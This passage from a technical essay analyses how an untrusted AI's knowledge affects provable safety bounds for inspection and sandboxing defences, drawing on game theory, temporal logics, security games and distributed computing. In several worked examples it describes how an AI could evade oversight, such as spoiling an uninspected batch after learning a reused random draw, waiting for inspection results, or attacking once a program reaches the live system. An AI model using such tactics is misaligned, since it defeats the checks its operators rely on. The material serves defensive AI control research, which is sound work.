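An adversary can always ignore what it knows. A prophetic adversary can ignore the future, and colluding copies can ignore each other's observations, so the inequality covers them as well. It compares only the greatest harm that adversaries could do when they face the same defence and have the same moves. A particular AI may do less harm when it knows more, for instance because it learns that a command would delete real files.

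Not every pair of adversaries can be ranked this way. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues, 2017) studies systems with timers that run for random lengths of time, and a player that in effect bets on which timer will run out first. It compares two memoryless players, one that sees how long each timer will run in total and one that sees only the order in which they will run out. In one system, the second timer hasn't started when the player must bet, so the player that sees the order learns nothing useful and wins with probability 1/2. The player that sees lengths bets on the first timer if its length is below the midpoint of its range, and wins with probability 3/4. In another system, one timer has already run out. The player that sees lengths can't tell which, so it can't win with certainty, but the player that sees the order can. An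 analyst who can't decide between two such assumptions can model an adversary that sees both kinds of information, and the inequality guarantees that the resulting bound holds for each.

The same study shows how a modeller can accidentally create a prophetic adversary. When two timers start, the model draws their lengths and stores them in the state. A player that sees the full state can bet before either timer runs out and win with probability 1, whereas one that cannot see the stored lengths wins with probability 1/2. D'Argenio and colleagues also report that an earlier attempt to fix the problem still allowed prophetic strategies, and even strategies that could change the future. A defence has the same weakness if it keeps the seed of its random number generator in memory, because an adversary that sees the full state can then work out every later draw.

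Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2007), in *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler*, give a smaller example. A program picks 0 or 1 at random, with equal odds, and accepts only that value, while an opponent chooses which value to send. The opponent succeeds with probability at most 1/2 if the program picks after receiving the value, but with probability 1 if the program picks beforehand and the opponent sees the full state. If the pick is private, its timing should make no difference.

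They also show that hiding a random choice from the attackers is not enough if another part of the model can react to it. In their example, a receiver chooses at random which of two senders gets through, then emits the same signal either way. Two attackers are waiting for the signal, and only one can receive it. A scheduler, which decides the order in which the programs act, sees the receiver's choice. It can give the signal to the first attacker if the first sender got through and to the second attacker otherwise, so the attacker that responds reveals which sender got through. A model with a bounded AI and an omniscient scheduler can leak in the same way. The information limit has to cover every open choice through which the AI could learn the secret, including the order in which parallel programs run.

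### Worst case within the limits

A bounded adversary is still a worst-case adversary because the maximum covers every uniform strategy. Like a proof in the omniscient model, the bound assumes nothing about the AI's goals. It still holds after retraining if both the AI's moves and its observations stay the same. A new memory tool can therefore invalidate the bound even if it adds no new way to do damage.

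Computing power also remains unlimited, because a uniform strategy can be any function of the observations, however hard to compute. Suppose that in the ten-batch example the defence publishes its draw, encrypted under a public key that the AI can also see. Even if no practical computer can decrypt the draw, a function that decrypts it exists, and a bounded adversary can use it. In this model the AI therefore knows the draw, and the probability of harm goes back to 1. As with the password in the omniscient model, an analyst who wants to count the encryption as protection has to assume separately that the AI can't break it.

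### What isolation buys in interactive proofs

Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied players with unlimited computing power but limited information. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing time questions a prover that claims a statement is true but may be lying. Some prover can convince the checker if the statement is true, but no prover can if it is false, except with a small probability. The prover knows the questions so far but not the random choices behind later ones.

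Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that one prover can convince the checker of the answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They include finding which side can force a win in many board games on large boards. The checker needs randomness because, if the prover could predict its questions, the prover could send the whole conversation in one message, and the method would cover only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

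A second prover helps if the checker can keep the two apart. Suppose the provers claim that a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The map has four countries, each bordering the other three, so the claim is false. In each round the checker picks one of the six borders at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the two countries on it. It then asks the second prover for the colour of one of those two countries, also picked at random. The provers pass if the first prover's two colours differ and the second prover's answer agrees with them.

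A single prover that hears both questions always passes by answering "red and blue" for any border, then repeating the matching colour. If the provers are isolated, the second hears only the name of one country, so its strategy amounts to a fixed list of four colours. Only three colours are available, so at least two countries on the list share a colour. The checker picks the border between them with probability 1/6. The first prover has to give those countries different colours, so it contradicts the list on at least one of them, and the checker has asked the second prover about that one with probability at least 1/2. The provers therefore fail each round with probability at least 1/12, and they pass 100 rounds with probability at most (11/12)¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 6,000. This holds even if they communicate between rounds, because the checker picks each border independently at random.

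The checker could ask for the whole list of colours for such a small map, but the method is useful when the list is far too long to read. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that two isolated provers can convince the checker that a solution exists for exactly the problems in NEXP, whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Their provers answer from an algebraically encoded version of the solution, which spreads any error over so many places that a few random questions are likely to detect it.

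The provers may also share quantum entanglement, a link between particles that cannot carry messages but can correlate the provers' answers more strongly than any prior agreement could. For a fixed set of questions, this can only help liars, by the same inequality as before. But honest provers can use entanglement too, and the checker can design questions that test whether they are using it as instructed. In 2020, Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that a checker can verify exactly the problems in RE with the help of such provers. This class includes the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no computer can solve in general. All three theorems take the provers' isolation, or lack of it, as given. A protocol designed for isolated provers may accept false statements if the provers have a hidden channel.

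### Probability claims depend on the assumed adversary

In *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, Halpern and Tuttle (1993) asked what it means to say that something has a given probability when some choices have no known odds. They analysed such claims as bets and distinguished three roles for an adversary, each of which can change the answer.

The first adversary makes all the choices that have no known odds. Fixing those choices leaves only random steps, just as fixing a strategy does in an MDP. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) applies this to Alice, who picks either a fair coin or a double-headed one, with no known odds. Heads has probability 1/2 in the runs with the fair coin and 1 in the runs with the double-headed coin, but no overall probability. Even after 100 heads in a row, an observer can't calculate the probability that the coin is double-headed without a starting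 probability for Alice's choice. In the same way, 100 honest deliveries do not by themselves yield a probability that an untrusted AI will remain honest. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* treats the adversary's choice of protocol similarly, with a separate probability distribution for each possible choice.

The second adversary is the opponent in the bet, and what matters is how much it knows. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it. An even bet on heads is fair against an opponent who hasn't looked. It is a losing bet against one who has looked and can choose whether to bet, even though the coin and your own knowledge are the same in both cases. In the ten-batch example, the operators say that any given batch has a 1/10 chance of going uninspected. They can safely rely on those odds only if the AI, which chooses the batch to bet on, hasn't seen the schedule.

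The third adversary chooses when to place the bet, which matters in systems where the players share no clock. Timing can change the odds even with a shared clock. Suppose that in Zamir and Moses's example, Bob replies to Alice before they fire, saying "yes" if a message reached him and "no" if none did. Alice fires either way, so the two still fire together with probability 0.99. But with probability 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.009, both of her messages get lost and Bob's "no" gets through, so she fires knowing that he won't. The 1/10 figure for the ten batches also changes over time, as it did for the AI that watched nine inspections and waited for the tenth batch.

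## When the adversary's knowledge makes no difference

Extra knowledge never lowers the greatest harm an adversary can cause, but it doesn't always raise it. If the defence follows a fixed rule with no random choices, and the claim guarantees certainty, an omniscient adversary can cause no more harm than one that can only count its own turns. An analyst proving such a claim therefore loses nothing by assuming an omniscient adversary, and showing that the AI is ignorant would not help.

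### Replaying a harmful run

In the five-state system from earlier, an AI writes programs and the defence decides where each one runs. Suppose the defence now repeatedly sends two programs to the sandbox and then one to the live system. While a program is running, the AI can either finish, which brings its next program up for review, or attack. An attack damages the live system, but in the sandbox it has no effect and the program keeps running there. The AI gets no sign of which machine its program is on.

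This ignorance doesn't protect the system. The strategy "finish, finish, attack" does damage on the AI's third turn and doesn't depend on anything the AI observes. It is therefore uniform, and a bounded adversary can follow it as well as an omniscient one can.

The same argument works for any harmful run if the defence's rule is deterministic and nothing else in the system is random. Let b₁, b₂, …, bₖ be the AI's moves in a run that ends in harm. Suppose a second AI starts from the same state and plays bⱼ on its turn j, whatever it sees. If the two runs have agreed so far, they also agree at the next step, because the defence's rule gives the same move after the same history and the second AI's next move comes from the list. By induction, the second run repeats the first and ends in harm. So if any adversary can cause harm, one that only counts its turns can too.

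Isolating several copies of the AI doesn't change this, since each copy can replay its own part of the harmful run. The general fact behind this, used in *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013), is that if all the players in a system remember their observations, then for every path through the system they have uniform strategies that together produce exactly that path.

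The argument doesn't cover how the AI would come to choose the right moves, but a sure guarantee has to exclude lucky guesses too. Keeping a fixed rule secret therefore doesn't help the proof. Suppose the operators in the ten-batch example always leave batch 4 uninspected and tell nobody. The AI can follow the plan "spoil batch 4" without observing anything, so the maximum probability of harm over its possible plans is 1.

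### An opponent that counts turns

Chatterjee and colleagues prove a result of this kind (Proposition 2.4) for a defence that sees only part of the state. In their model, player 1 chooses an action based on its observations, and player 2, who sees everything, picks the next state from those the action permits. Player 1 can be read as the defence, and player 2 as the AI together with everything else outside the defence's control. A counting strategy for player 2 depends only on the number of turns so far, the present state and player 1's latest action. They show that player 1 has a strategy that achieves its objective against every opponent if and only if it has one that achieves it against every opponent with a counting strategy.

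One direction is immediate, because every counting strategy is a strategy. For the converse, suppose some opponent defeats a deterministic strategy of player 1. The two strategies together produce a single play, which passes through states ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on. A counting opponent can reproduce this play by moving to ℓₙ whenever the turn number, current state and latest action match those just before ℓₙ in the play, and making any permitted move otherwise. That counting opponent also defeats player 1's strategy. A deterministic strategy that beats every counting opponent therefore beats every opponent.

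Player 2 needs to know the current state here only because it picks the next state directly, and the current state determines which next states are allowed. Chatterjee and Doyen (2014) remove this requirement in *Games with a Weak Adversary*. Once the other players have fixed deterministic strategies, the game reduces to an ordinary graph, and a player who sees nothing can, by counting steps, follow any path that a fully informed player can.

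The AI needs only one harmful run, which it can replay, but the defence's rule has to work in every run. The defence therefore often needs to see what the AI has done. Limiting what the defence can see can make a safe system unsafe, even when limiting what the AI can see makes no difference.

### Zero risk and small risk

Random steps alone don't make the adversary's knowledge matter. Chatterjee and colleagues remark that for safety objectives, winning with probability 1 and winning surely coincide. A claim that harm has probability zero is therefore equivalent to a guarantee that harm never occurs. An adversary can refute it by replaying the AI's moves from the harmful run, which succeeds whenever the random steps come out the same way.

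With ten batches, an AI that can't see the draw can still spoil batch 4, which causes harm whenever the draw is 4. The claim of zero risk is therefore false even for this AI. Seeing the draw raises the maximum probability of harm from 1/10 to 1, which matters only to someone willing to accept a risk of 1/10.

If there are no random steps, a probabilistic guarantee adds nothing to a sure one. Every deterministic strategy of the AI either leads to harm or doesn't, so the greatest probability of harm is 0 or 1, and by the replay argument it is the same for both adversary models. The AI's ignorance can therefore improve the result only when there are random steps and the guarantee is probabilistic.

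| | Claim: no harm, or harm with probability zero | Claim: harm with probability at most p, where 0 < p < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No random steps | knowledge makes no difference | knowledge makes no difference |
| Some random steps | knowledge makes no difference | knowledge can make a difference |

The random steps can come from outside the defence. If hardware fails at random, an AI that can see the failures may do more harm than one that cannot, even when the defence is deterministic.

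### An AI that cannot count

The replay argument needs an adversary that can act differently on different turns, which a deterministic stateless AI can't do if it gets the same input every time. In the sandbox example, this AI has only two strategies. It can always finish, which does no harm, or always attack, in which case its first program stays in the sandbox forever and the third never reaches the live system. The defence is therefore safe against this AI, although a harmful run exists.

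Bulling and Jamroga illustrate the same point with an absent-minded husband. If he doesn't kiss his wife in the morning, she is likely to get angry, and if he kisses her more than once, she may become suspicious. One kiss would be fine, but he can't remember whether he has already kissed her, so no deterministic memoryless strategy ensures that he does it exactly once.

The exception disappears if the AI chooses at random. Suppose the stateless AI attacks with probability a on every turn, where 0 < a < 1. A program in the sandbox attacks n times in a row with probability aⁿ, which tends to zero, so it eventually finishes. Every third program therefore reaches the live system, where it attacks with probability a. After k programs have run there, the probability that none has done damage is (1 − a)ᵏ, which is about 0.007 for a = 0.01 and k = 500. The greatest probability of harm is 1 for a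 random stateless AI, compared with zero for a deterministic one.

Flipping a coin wouldn't save the husband, assuming he has to avoid a second kiss forever. If he kisses with the same nonzero probability at every moment, he will eventually do it again. An AI that wants to cause harm is in a better position because it needs to get lucky only once.

Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, study games in which one player tries to reach a target, the other tries to avoid it, and each sees only signals about the state. They prove that either the avoiding player has a strategy that surely succeeds, or an opponent who picks every action uniformly at random reaches the target with nonzero probability whatever the avoiding player does. The random opponent uses no memory, observations or clock. If the target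 is harm, a defence that cannot guarantee safety against an omniscient AI cannot guarantee it against this opponent either.

The theorem allows the probability to be very small. If harm requires 20 particular choices in a row, each from 100 options, random play produces them with probability 100⁻²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. That is enough to refute a sure guarantee, but hardly any probabilistic guarantee would be strict enough to exclude it.

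Since LLMs usually sample their outputs, a safety case cannot normally rely on the exception. Operators could switch sampling off, but they would also have to make the AI's inputs identical at every moment in question. A timestamp or running total in the prompt, or any form of hidden memory described earlier, would let the AI behave differently between turns.

### Alternating-time temporal logic

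Researchers who verify systems with several players often write their claims in a formal logic, which a computer can then check against a model. A standard choice is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), introduced by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman. Its characteristic formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, means that the players in group A have a joint strategy that achieves the goal γ whatever everyone else does. With G for "always", F for "eventually" and ¬ for "not", the claim that the defence can keep the system safe is

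⟨⟨defence⟩⟩ G ¬harm.

*Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games* (Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga, 2015) explains the logic with a prison escape. Frank, a prisoner, has a key to his cell and knows the two passwords he needs to get past the guards at the two exits. Charlie, another guard, watches him and can keep quiet or raise the alarm. Frank cannot guarantee his escape alone, so ⟨⟨Frank⟩⟩ F escaped is false. He and Charlie can guarantee it together, so ⟨⟨Frank, Charlie⟩⟩ F escaped is true. ⟨⟨Charlie⟩⟩ G ¬escaped is also true, because Charlie can always raise the alarm. To check this last formula, one picks a strategy for Charlie and examines every run in which he follows it, while Frank may do anything the model's rules allow.

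In a second version of the story, Frank knows both passwords but not which guard expects which. Charlie's silence no longer ensures Frank's escape, so Frank first has to ask Charlie about the guards. ATL with imperfect information handles this by requiring uniform strategies, but only from the players inside the brackets. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) defines its version of the logic by making this one change. Frank's ignorance therefore affects what he can guarantee, but not what Charlie can. If Charlie always keeps quiet, Frank may still give the right password by luck, so Charlie's silence can't guarantee that Frank stays in prison, whether or not Frank knows which guard expects which password.

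An analyst could therefore record everything the AI cannot see, check ⟨⟨defence⟩⟩ G ¬harm, and get the same answer as for an omniscient AI. This isn't a defect in the logic, because the formula expresses a sure guarantee, whose definition need not mention the opponent's strategy. By the replay argument, accounting for the AI's limits would rarely have mattered. It would have mattered for a deterministic stateless AI, and in that case the formula is conservative.

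ATL does express limits on the defence, and Bulling and Jamroga distinguish two readings of ability. In their example, two robots push a carriage around three positions, and robot 1 cannot tell position 0 from position 2. If the carriage starts at 0, robot 1 has a uniform strategy that keeps it away from 2, which is enough on the objective reading. The subjective reading requires a strategy that works from every state that looks to robot 1 like the present one. Robot 1 has no such strategy, because for all it can tell, the carriage is already at 2, and so it doesn't know that its strategy will work. If a defence doesn't know its starting state, its operators can rely on it only if it has the subjective kind of ability.

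### "The AI cannot guarantee harm"

An analyst who wants the AI's ignorance to count might put the AI inside the brackets and try to prove

¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ F harm,

which means that the AI has no strategy that guarantees harm. The logic now requires the AI's strategies to be uniform, so its information limits do affect the answer. But the claim is much weaker than safety. Suppose the defence in the ten-batch example inspects only one batch, chosen at random, and leaves nine uninspected. The AI cannot guarantee harm, because the batch it spoils might be the one that the defence inspects. Yet a spoiled batch gets through nine times out of ten.

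In Chatterjee and colleagues' Example 2.3, which is worse still, the defence moves each round to one of two states that look the same to the AI, and the AI then plays a or b. In one state, b leads to harm and a leads to another round. In the other, the effects are reversed. No deterministic strategy guarantees harm for the AI, because for each one there is a defence that happens to pick the state where the AI's guess is wrong in every round. The defence can't guarantee safety either, because whichever state it picks first, some AI guesses correctly.

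If the AI instead tosses a fair coin in every round, it guesses correctly with probability 1/2 whatever the defence does. The system then survives ten rounds with probability 1/1,024, and harm eventually occurs with probability 1. An analyst could therefore correctly prove ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ F harm for a system that random guessing will almost surely defeat. Doyen (2024), in *Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular*, describes the same structure as repeated matching pennies, in which one player hides heads or tails, the other guesses, and they play again after every wrong guess. Doyen calls it counter-intuitive that the guesser cannot ensure a win, and attributes this to the restriction to deterministic strategies.

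The two claims differ in who chooses first. The system is safe only if the defence has one rule that works against every strategy of the AI. The AI is unable to guarantee harm if each of its strategies fails against some behaviour of the defence, which can be different for each strategy. This is as if the defence could choose its draw after learning the AI's strategy.

In games where the players take turns and see everything, this distinction disappears. Donald Martin proved in 1975, in a theorem that Chatterjee and colleagues quote, that all such games with objectives of the kind discussed here are determined, meaning that either one player has a strategy that surely achieves its objective or the other has a strategy that surely prevents it. If an omniscient AI cannot guarantee harm in such a game, then some defence can guarantee safety. Analysts used to the omniscient model may apply this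 inference to a bounded AI, for which it is invalid.

Allowing the AI to randomise, and reading "guarantee" as "with probability 1", corrects the verdict on Example 2.3. It doesn't help with the ten batches, where an AI that can't see the draw has no strategy that causes harm with probability 1. A theorem by Bertrand and colleagues implies that, when both sides see only part of the state and may randomise, one of three things is true: the AI can cause harm with probability 1, the defence can surely prevent it, or each side can secure a nonzero probability of the outcome it wants. The ten-batch example falls in the third group whether the defence inspects nine batches, which leaves a risk of 1/10, or one, which leaves a risk of 9/10. The theorem therefore restores a kind of determinacy, but the risk still has to be calculated separately.

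The formula "the AI has no strategy that produces harm" is safe to use in one situation, when the model already contains a fixed, deterministic defence, the AI makes all the remaining choices, and the AI can remember its observations. The formula then means the same as "no run is harmful". Bulling and Jamroga show that this equivalence fails under the memoryless version of the logic, with the husband as their counterexample. A computer check that allows only deterministic memoryless strategies could therefore certify the system with the sandbox and the live machine, even though a sampled LLM would eventually do damage there.

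### Strategy logic and the order of choices

Strategy logic treats strategies as variables, so a formula can specify who follows which strategy and in what order the choices are made. In the version with imperfect information that Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, study, every strategy variable also carries a label for what the strategy may observe. Safety against a bounded AI then becomes

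∃xᵈ ∀yᵒ (defence ▷ x)(AI ▷ y) G ¬harm.

The formula means that the defence has a strategy x, based on the observations d, which ensures that harm never occurs, whatever strategy y the AI follows based on the observations o. It states the AI's information limit explicitly, which the ATL formula could not do. Changing o still makes no difference to whether the formula is true, because strategies in this logic are deterministic and can count steps, so the replay argument applies.

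The limit on what the AI can observe starts to matter when somebody chooses a strategy after the AI does. Chatterjee and Doyen study games in which player 1 chooses a strategy, then an opponent with limited observations chooses one, and then a friendly third player chooses one in response. They apply this to software design, where engineers complete some modules of a program, an outside supplier completes others without access to all the private variables, and the engineers then finish the rest.

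Suppose the supplier is an AI, its module outputs a guess at a private bit that the engineers set last, and harm occurs if the guess is right. If the module cannot read the bit, the engineers can inspect its finished code, work out what it will guess, and set the bit to the other value. This guarantees safety only because the module cannot read the bit, since a module that could would always output the right value. The module must also be deterministic. If it guesses at random with equal odds, it is right half the time whichever value the engineers choose. The method therefore works better for a short, readable program written by an AI than for the AI itself, whose strategy nobody can work out in advance.

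Strategy logic can also assign one strategy to several players, which suits identical copies of a model. Suppose two copies receive the same input, and damage occurs if exactly one of them acts. If the copies follow the same deterministic rule, either both act or neither acts, so they never do damage even though a harmful run exists. As with the stateless AI, randomness removes the protection. If each copy independently acts with probability a, exactly one acts with probability 2a(1 − a), which reaches 1/2 when a = 1/2.

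### Ignorance as a relation between runs

A hyperproperty is a requirement on how several runs relate to one another, which no inspection of single runs can settle. Beutner and Finkbeiner build on the observation that acting under imperfect information is a hyperproperty. They express the uniformity of a strategy by comparing two runs in which one player follows it while all the others may behave differently. The condition is

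(same next action) W (the runs look different),

where "φ W ψ" means that φ holds until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does.

Their main result is that strategy logic with imperfect information is as expressive as HyperSL, a logic in which strategies see everything but formulas can compare runs. The equivalence holds for formulas that don't nest one strategic claim inside the description of a run. They translate into HyperSL by adding the condition above for each strategy. They translate back by placing several copies of the system side by side in one larger model and letting each strategy observe only its own copy.

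This is why the AI's ignorance makes no difference to a sure guarantee. Such a guarantee requires that each run, checked separately, contain no harm, but the AI's ignorance shows only in what it would have done in other runs. A probabilistic guarantee depends on those other runs too. An AI that cannot see a draw has to make the same choice for every value of the draw, and the guesses that fail reduce the probability of harm.

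Secrecy requirements also compare runs, so the replay argument doesn't cover them. As in the example of hi and lo, an AI that can read a secret and controls a public output can leak the secret by copying it. A deterministic AI that sees neither the secret nor anything that depends on it produces the same output whatever the secret is. It might print the right value by luck, but it would have printed that value even if the secret had been different. The AI's knowledge can therefore determine whether a secrecy requirement holds, even when the defence is deterministic and the requirement involves no probabilities.

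## Hidden randomness and the size of the gap

The AI's ignorance can improve a probabilistic guarantee when the defence relies on a hidden draw, a random choice that the AI cannot see before it acts. In the ten-batch example, hiding the draw lowers the greatest probability of harm from 1 to 1/10. The size of the gap depends on how many batches the defence inspects. If it inspects k batches, chosen uniformly at random, a blind AI's spoiled batch goes uninspected with probability (10 − k)/10, whereas an omniscient AI always finds an uninspected batch if there is one.

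| Batches inspected | Greatest probability of harm, blind AI | Greatest probability of harm, omniscient AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the omniscient model, nine inspections reduce the risk no more than zero inspections do. An analyst who used only that model and couldn't afford the tenth inspection would have no reason to pay for the other nine. If the AI is blind, skipping them raises the risk from 0.1 to 1.

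The number of values a hidden random draw can take limits the size of the gap. Suppose the defence draws one of N equally likely values, and this draw is the only thing a bounded AI can't see. Let w be the probability of harm from an omniscient AI. A bounded AI can guess the value and then act as the omniscient AI would if the guess were right. The guess is right with probability 1/N, so the bounded AI does harm with probability at least w/N. Hiding one coin toss can therefore at best halve the risk. If an omniscient AI is certain to do harm, reducing the risk to one in a thousand requires a draw with at least a thousand possible values.

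### One draw for two days

Suppose the AI now works for two days, delivering ten batches a day and spoiling at most one each day. The operators shut it down if they catch a spoiled batch. To save effort, the defence makes one random draw and skips checking the same batch number on both days. At the end of day one, the AI learns which number the defence skipped. It can deliver honest work on day one and spoil the batch with that number on day two, which does harm with probability 1.

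This attack works only if the defence reuses the draw, the AI learns the result, and the AI still remembers it on day two. If any of these conditions fails, the AI can only guess blindly, and a wrong guess gets it shut down, so the greatest probability of harm over the two days is 1/10.

A fresh draw each day is not enough if the AI learns the result of each inspection immediately. As described earlier, such an AI can wait for the tenth batch and spoil it only when it knows it won't be caught, and it gets a new chance every day. Over d days it does harm with probability 1 − 0.9ᵈ, which is 0.19 for two days and about 0.96 for thirty. If the operators hold back the results until the evening, the AI has to choose a batch without knowing whether it will be inspected, and the total risk stays at 1/10 however many days it works.

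### Guessing a covered coin

Standard software for checking MDPs does not hide the draw, even when the modeller intends it to be hidden. *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* (Giro and D'Argenio, 2007) shows this with a version of the Toss and Guess example in which one man, T, tosses the coin and another, G, guesses.

The software combines the two men into one MDP whose states record both the coin and the guess. Whether the coin has landed heads or tails, if G has not yet spoken, one available move leads to a correct guess, so the state has value 1. The value of the state before the toss is therefore 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 1. If G had to speak before the toss, the value would be 1/2, but the strategy also determines the order of moves and puts T first. The answer is 1 even if T always covers the coin until G has spoken.

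Giro and D'Argenio correct this by giving T and G separate uniform strategies. G cannot see the coin, so he says heads with the same probability q however it lands. He is right with probability 1/2 · q + 1/2 · (1 − q), which is 1/2 for every q.

The same correction makes a large difference in a more realistic case. *On the verification of Probabilistic I/O Automata with unspecified rates* (Giro and D'Argenio, 2009) studies a server that has to treat two clients fairly without being able to identify them. When two requests are waiting, the server tosses a coin to decide which to answer first. The paper calculates how likely one particular client is to get at least ten answers ahead of the other in a run that stops when either has received 20. The greatest probability is 0.99 if the adversary that times the requests sees everything. It is at most 0.07 if the timing of each client's requests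 depends only on what that client has observed, and even this is an overestimate, because any error in the method can only raise the figure.

They also checked a faster version of the server, which sometimes goes straight to the waiting client without tossing the coin again. Against an adversary with limited information, the faster version is less fair than the original. The omniscient analysis gives a figure close to 1 for both, so it would not help an engineer choose between them. *On model checking techniques for randomized distributed systems* (Baier, 2010) describes this as a general problem with the usual worst-case analysis, which often produces extreme probabilities that only unrealistic strategies can achieve.

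### An anonymity protocol that fails the usual test

The gap also affects claims about secrecy. *Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers* (Garcia, van Rossum and Sokolova, 2007) examines a protocol that David Chaum published in 1988. In its scenario, three cryptographers at dinner learn that their bill has been paid. They want to find out whether one of them or the US National Security Agency paid, without revealing which cryptographer it was if one of them did.

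Each pair of cryptographers tosses a coin that the third cannot see, so each of them sees two coins. Each then announces whether those two coins are the same or different, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. If none of them paid, the number of "different" announcements is even. If one paid, the reversed announcement makes the number odd. Four combinations of announcements have an odd number of "different", and each has probability 1/4 no matter which cryptographer paid. The announcements therefore show that one of the cryptographers paid, but not which one.

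The protocol doesn't specify the order in which the participants speak. In the usual analysis, a scheduler chooses the order and has access to the whole state, including who paid. It can always make the payer speak last, so anyone who knows this rule can identify the payer. The protocol then fails the test for anonymity, even though it is anonymous by design.

Garcia and colleagues therefore consider only what they call admissible schedulers, which must make equivalent choices after any two histories that look the same from outside and end in states with equivalent possible futures. They prove anonymity by exchanging two people's behaviour. If the cryptographers are Ann, Bob and Carl, any run in which Ann paid can be paired with one in which Bob paid and the coin that Ann and Bob share landed the other way. In the second run, Ann no longer reverses her announcement and Bob now reverses his,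 but the changed coin cancels this out for each of them, so both announcements stay the same. Carl never sees that coin. The coin tosses in the two runs are equally likely, and an admissible scheduler must treat the runs alike, so an observer cannot tell whether Ann or Bob paid.

Limiting what each cryptographer knows would not stop a scheduler from putting the payer last. The restricted strategies of Chadha and colleagues limit what a program's own choices can depend on, but the choice of which program runs next may still depend on the entire history. After the coin tosses, the only choice left is who speaks next, so the restriction leaves the scheduler free to choose the order. Another solution is to fix the speaking order in the protocol, as an earlier analysis cited by Garcia and colleagues did. The defence can then enforce a rule instead of relying on an assumption about what the scheduler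 knows.

### Knowing the procedure without knowing the draw

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle, as this is now called, suggests assuming that an untrusted AI knows how the defence makes its draw, but not the result. A bounded adversary in effect already knows the procedure, because the maximum is taken over strategies that include the one that best exploits it.

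Suppose the defence's draw is biased, so that it skips batch 4 with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.7/9. An AI that knows the procedure can then spoil batch 4 and cause harm with probability 0.3. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so at least one must be 1/10 or more. The uniform draw is the best procedure against such an AI because it keeps all of them at 1/10.

Could the operators do better by keeping the procedure secret? John von Neumann's minimax theorem, from 1928, implies that the best procedure gains nothing from secrecy. Let L(x, y) be the expected loss when the defence chooses its action with probabilities x and the AI chooses its action with probabilities y. If each side has finitely many actions, then

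min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y).

On the left, the AI picks y knowing the defence's procedure x, and on the right, the defence picks x knowing the AI's procedure y. In the ten-batch example, both sides equal 1/10. An AI that picks its batch uniformly at random does harm with probability 1/10 whatever procedure the defence uses, so no secret procedure could bring the worst case below 1/10.

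When some batches matter more than others, the defence does best by inspecting them with unequal probabilities. Suppose there are two batches and the defence can inspect one. A spoiled batch A costs 3 million pounds if it gets through, and a spoiled batch B costs 1 million. If the defence skips A with probability q, the AI causes an expected loss of 3q million pounds by spoiling A or 1 − q million by spoiling B. These are equal at q = 1/4, where the expected loss is 0.75 million. If the defence chose by flipping a fair coin, the expected loss would be 1.5 million, because the AI would always spoil A. Even if the AI knew that q was 1/4, it could not raise the expected loss above 0.75 million.

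Researchers on security games use this kind of calculation to plan patrols and checkpoints. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains that the usual model assumes an attacker who watches the defender for some time, learns how often each target is guarded, and picks the best target given those frequencies. The attacker knows the defender's policy but not where the guards will be on the day. The defender chooses the policy that works best against such an attacker, and the solution is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption fails if the attacker does little surveillance or can't see the guards, for instance because they are plainclothes police. A Nash equilibrium is then more suitable, because it has each side best respond to the other's policy without observing it before choosing.

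A defender may not know whether an attacker can observe its policy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that this often doesn't matter. If the attacker can attack only one target, and any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, then the best policy against an attacker who observes it is also a Nash equilibrium policy. For other cases, the paper analyses a model in which the attacker observes the policy with some probability.

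Computing a safety bound takes less information than analyzing these games, because the bound counts only harm. The analyst can treat the AI as if harm were its only goal, which makes the game zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies. An AI with other goals can't do more harm than the bound allows, and may do less.

An AI with access to months of inspection records is like the attacker who watches the guards. It can learn the inspection frequencies, but knowing them doesn't help if the defence already uses the best procedure and makes a fresh draw each time. The draws must also be unpredictable, and they may not be if they come from a weak random number generator.

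### Reaching agreement against different adversaries

Research on distributed computing has measured the value of hidden randomness by comparing how long algorithms take against different adversaries. In the consensus problem, n processes each start with a value and must agree on one of those values. Some processes may crash, and an adversary decides which process takes the next step. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement under these conditions, but randomised algorithms can reach it with probability 1. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) surveys how many steps they need.

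| Adversary | What it sees when it picks the next process | Expected steps per process, best known algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, or strong | everything so far, including private coin tosses | proportional to n |
| Intermediate | part of the state, such as the types of pending operations but not their locations | proportional to log n |
| Oblivious | nothing; it fixes the whole order in advance | proportional to log log n |

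For a million processes, n is 1,000,000 and log log n (base 2) is about 4.3, though constant factors also matter. The figure for the adaptive adversary can't improve by more than a constant factor, because that adversary can force the processes to take a total number of steps proportional to n², so at least one of the n processes must take a number proportional to n. Nobody knows whether log log n is the best possible against the oblivious adversary. A constant number of steps might be enough, so the true gap may be even larger.

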